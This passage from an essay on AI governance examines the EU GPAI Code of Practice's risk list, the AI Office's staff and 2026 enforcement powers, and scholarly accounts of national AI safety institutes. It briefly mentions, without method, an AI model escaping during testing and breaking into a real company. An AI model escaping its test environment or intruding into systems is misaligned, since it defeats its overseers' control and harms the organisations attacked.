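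The drafters reasoned that a systemic risk had to come from a model's most advanced capabilities, and that other laws dealt better with the optional risks. British ministers had made a similar argument at Bletchley when they left discrimination to other forums. The digital rights group CDT disputes both points in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers, so more advanced capabilities can come with more discrimination. It also argues that the other laws leave gaps. For example, the Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission has since designated ChatGPT under that law, which closes part of the gap for one company's product.

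Companies also pushed for a weaker code and threatened not to sign, and the Trump administration supported them. Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors saw the optional list as a sign that the process was giving way to corporate interests. Pressure from companies may have helped push discrimination down the list. The four remaining risks were also fairly easy for the leading companies to accept, because most of these companies already tested for similar risks under their own safety frameworks.

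The drafters' backgrounds may have mattered too. Yoshua Bengio, one of the experts who chaired the drafting, had also advised Britain's Taskforce. Similar priorities in London and Brussels may therefore partly reflect the same people's views, whatever the communiqués contained.

The final code, published in July 2025, dropped the formal tiers. Torchio and Goodgeri welcomed this as the end of a hierarchy among systemic risks, but some hierarchy seems to remain. Signatories must look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have to assess only the four named risks every time. The code also kept the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to advanced capabilities, which a company can use to argue that discrimination doesn't count.

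### Staff and powers in 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, access models and order companies to reduce risks. According to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. No other safety institute in the comparison has powers like these.

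The office has relatively few people to use them. In Soares' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026), a Commission official put its staff at 145, with 38 on the safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The code's chairs wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the systemic-risk rules. With the present safety team, that would mean between two and eight staff per company. But the chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

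Britain's institute had about 250 employees by September 2025, according to Torchio and Goodgeri, although it had no law to enforce. The code's chairs attributed the institute's success to fast hiring, unusually high pay and headhunters who travelled to California, and urged the Commission to copy these methods. Most of the office's safety staff do have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, as the commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the Parliament in a reply reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In July 2026 the office appointed Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who specialises in verifying and controlling AI systems, as lead scientific adviser.

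The office's €46.5 million was set-up money, so it isn't comparable to Britain's yearly funding. But the office's budget does seem tight. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests to those two companies concerned the summer's break-ins, and that the office had judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient. A body without legal powers could only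 have asked the companies to volunteer more information.

### Does a law last longer than a communiqué?

The AI Act survived two changes in the headline risk. Experts were still drafting the code when the Paris summit took place in February 2025, but they kept loss of control on their list. Enforcement began on schedule in August 2026, six months after the New Delhi summit and despite American pressure. In the United States, by contrast, the commerce secretary changed the institute's name and tasks in a single announcement.

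The EU's law also revived the companies' Seoul promise on safety frameworks, which the later summits had stopped following up. The code requires signatories to write a framework that defines levels of risk, and to finish it at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and several others have signed. Meta has not, but it must still comply with the Act by other means.

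Still, legislators can change a law, and in July 2026 they postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These rules contain many of the Act's protections against discrimination, and the code's drafters had cited those protections as a reason for making discrimination an optional risk in the code. The same amendments enlarged the AI Office's role. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the office became solely responsible for AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model. So the law protected work on frontier risks better than work on societal harms.

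The four risks are easier to change than the Act because they appear only in the code, which is due for review by 2027. The Commission could support a different list without asking the Parliament to change the law. A legal mandate also does not guarantee funding, as the comparison with Britain shows.

A law can also be slow to adapt. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that developers' duties cover a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, points out that the Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market. It is unclear how the office's powers apply to an unreleased model that escapes during a test and breaks into a real company. American agencies could write guidance on such incidents without settling that question, although nobody would have to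 follow it.

### What scholars have found

In the main study of how governments designed these institutes, Araujo and colleagues group the British, American and Japanese bodies as a "first wave". All three are technical government bodies that work on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. Their main activity is evaluation, which supports their work on research, standards and cooperation. The EU AI Office does some of the same work but falls outside the group because it is also a regulator.

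The study gives the summits a large role. It stresses British influence on all three institutes and treats their focus on safety as a natural result of their origins around Bletchley. The Centre for Future Generations puts more weight on national ambition, arguing that institutes spread because each country wanted to shape international AI governance according to its own vision. Guo and Zhang give the summits the smallest role because they think each government responds to a shared alarm with its usual kind of administration.

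The three accounts differ more in emphasis than in tested claims about causes. Araujo and colleagues leave aside why the institutes emerged, and the Centre for Future Generations lists the reasons for the institutes' goals among its unanswered questions. The accounts are also compatible, since a government might found an institute to gain influence, announce it at a summit because ministers are watching, and then build it in its usual way. A proper test would have to include the 22 Bletchley signatories that had no such body a year later, because they had agreed to the same text as those that did.

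Araujo and colleagues predicted that France might begin a second wave of institutes with more emphasis on innovation, which could also appeal to developing countries such as India. India's institute partly fits this prediction, with its plans for Indian data and languages. France's institute fits it less well, because its tasks hardly concern innovation.
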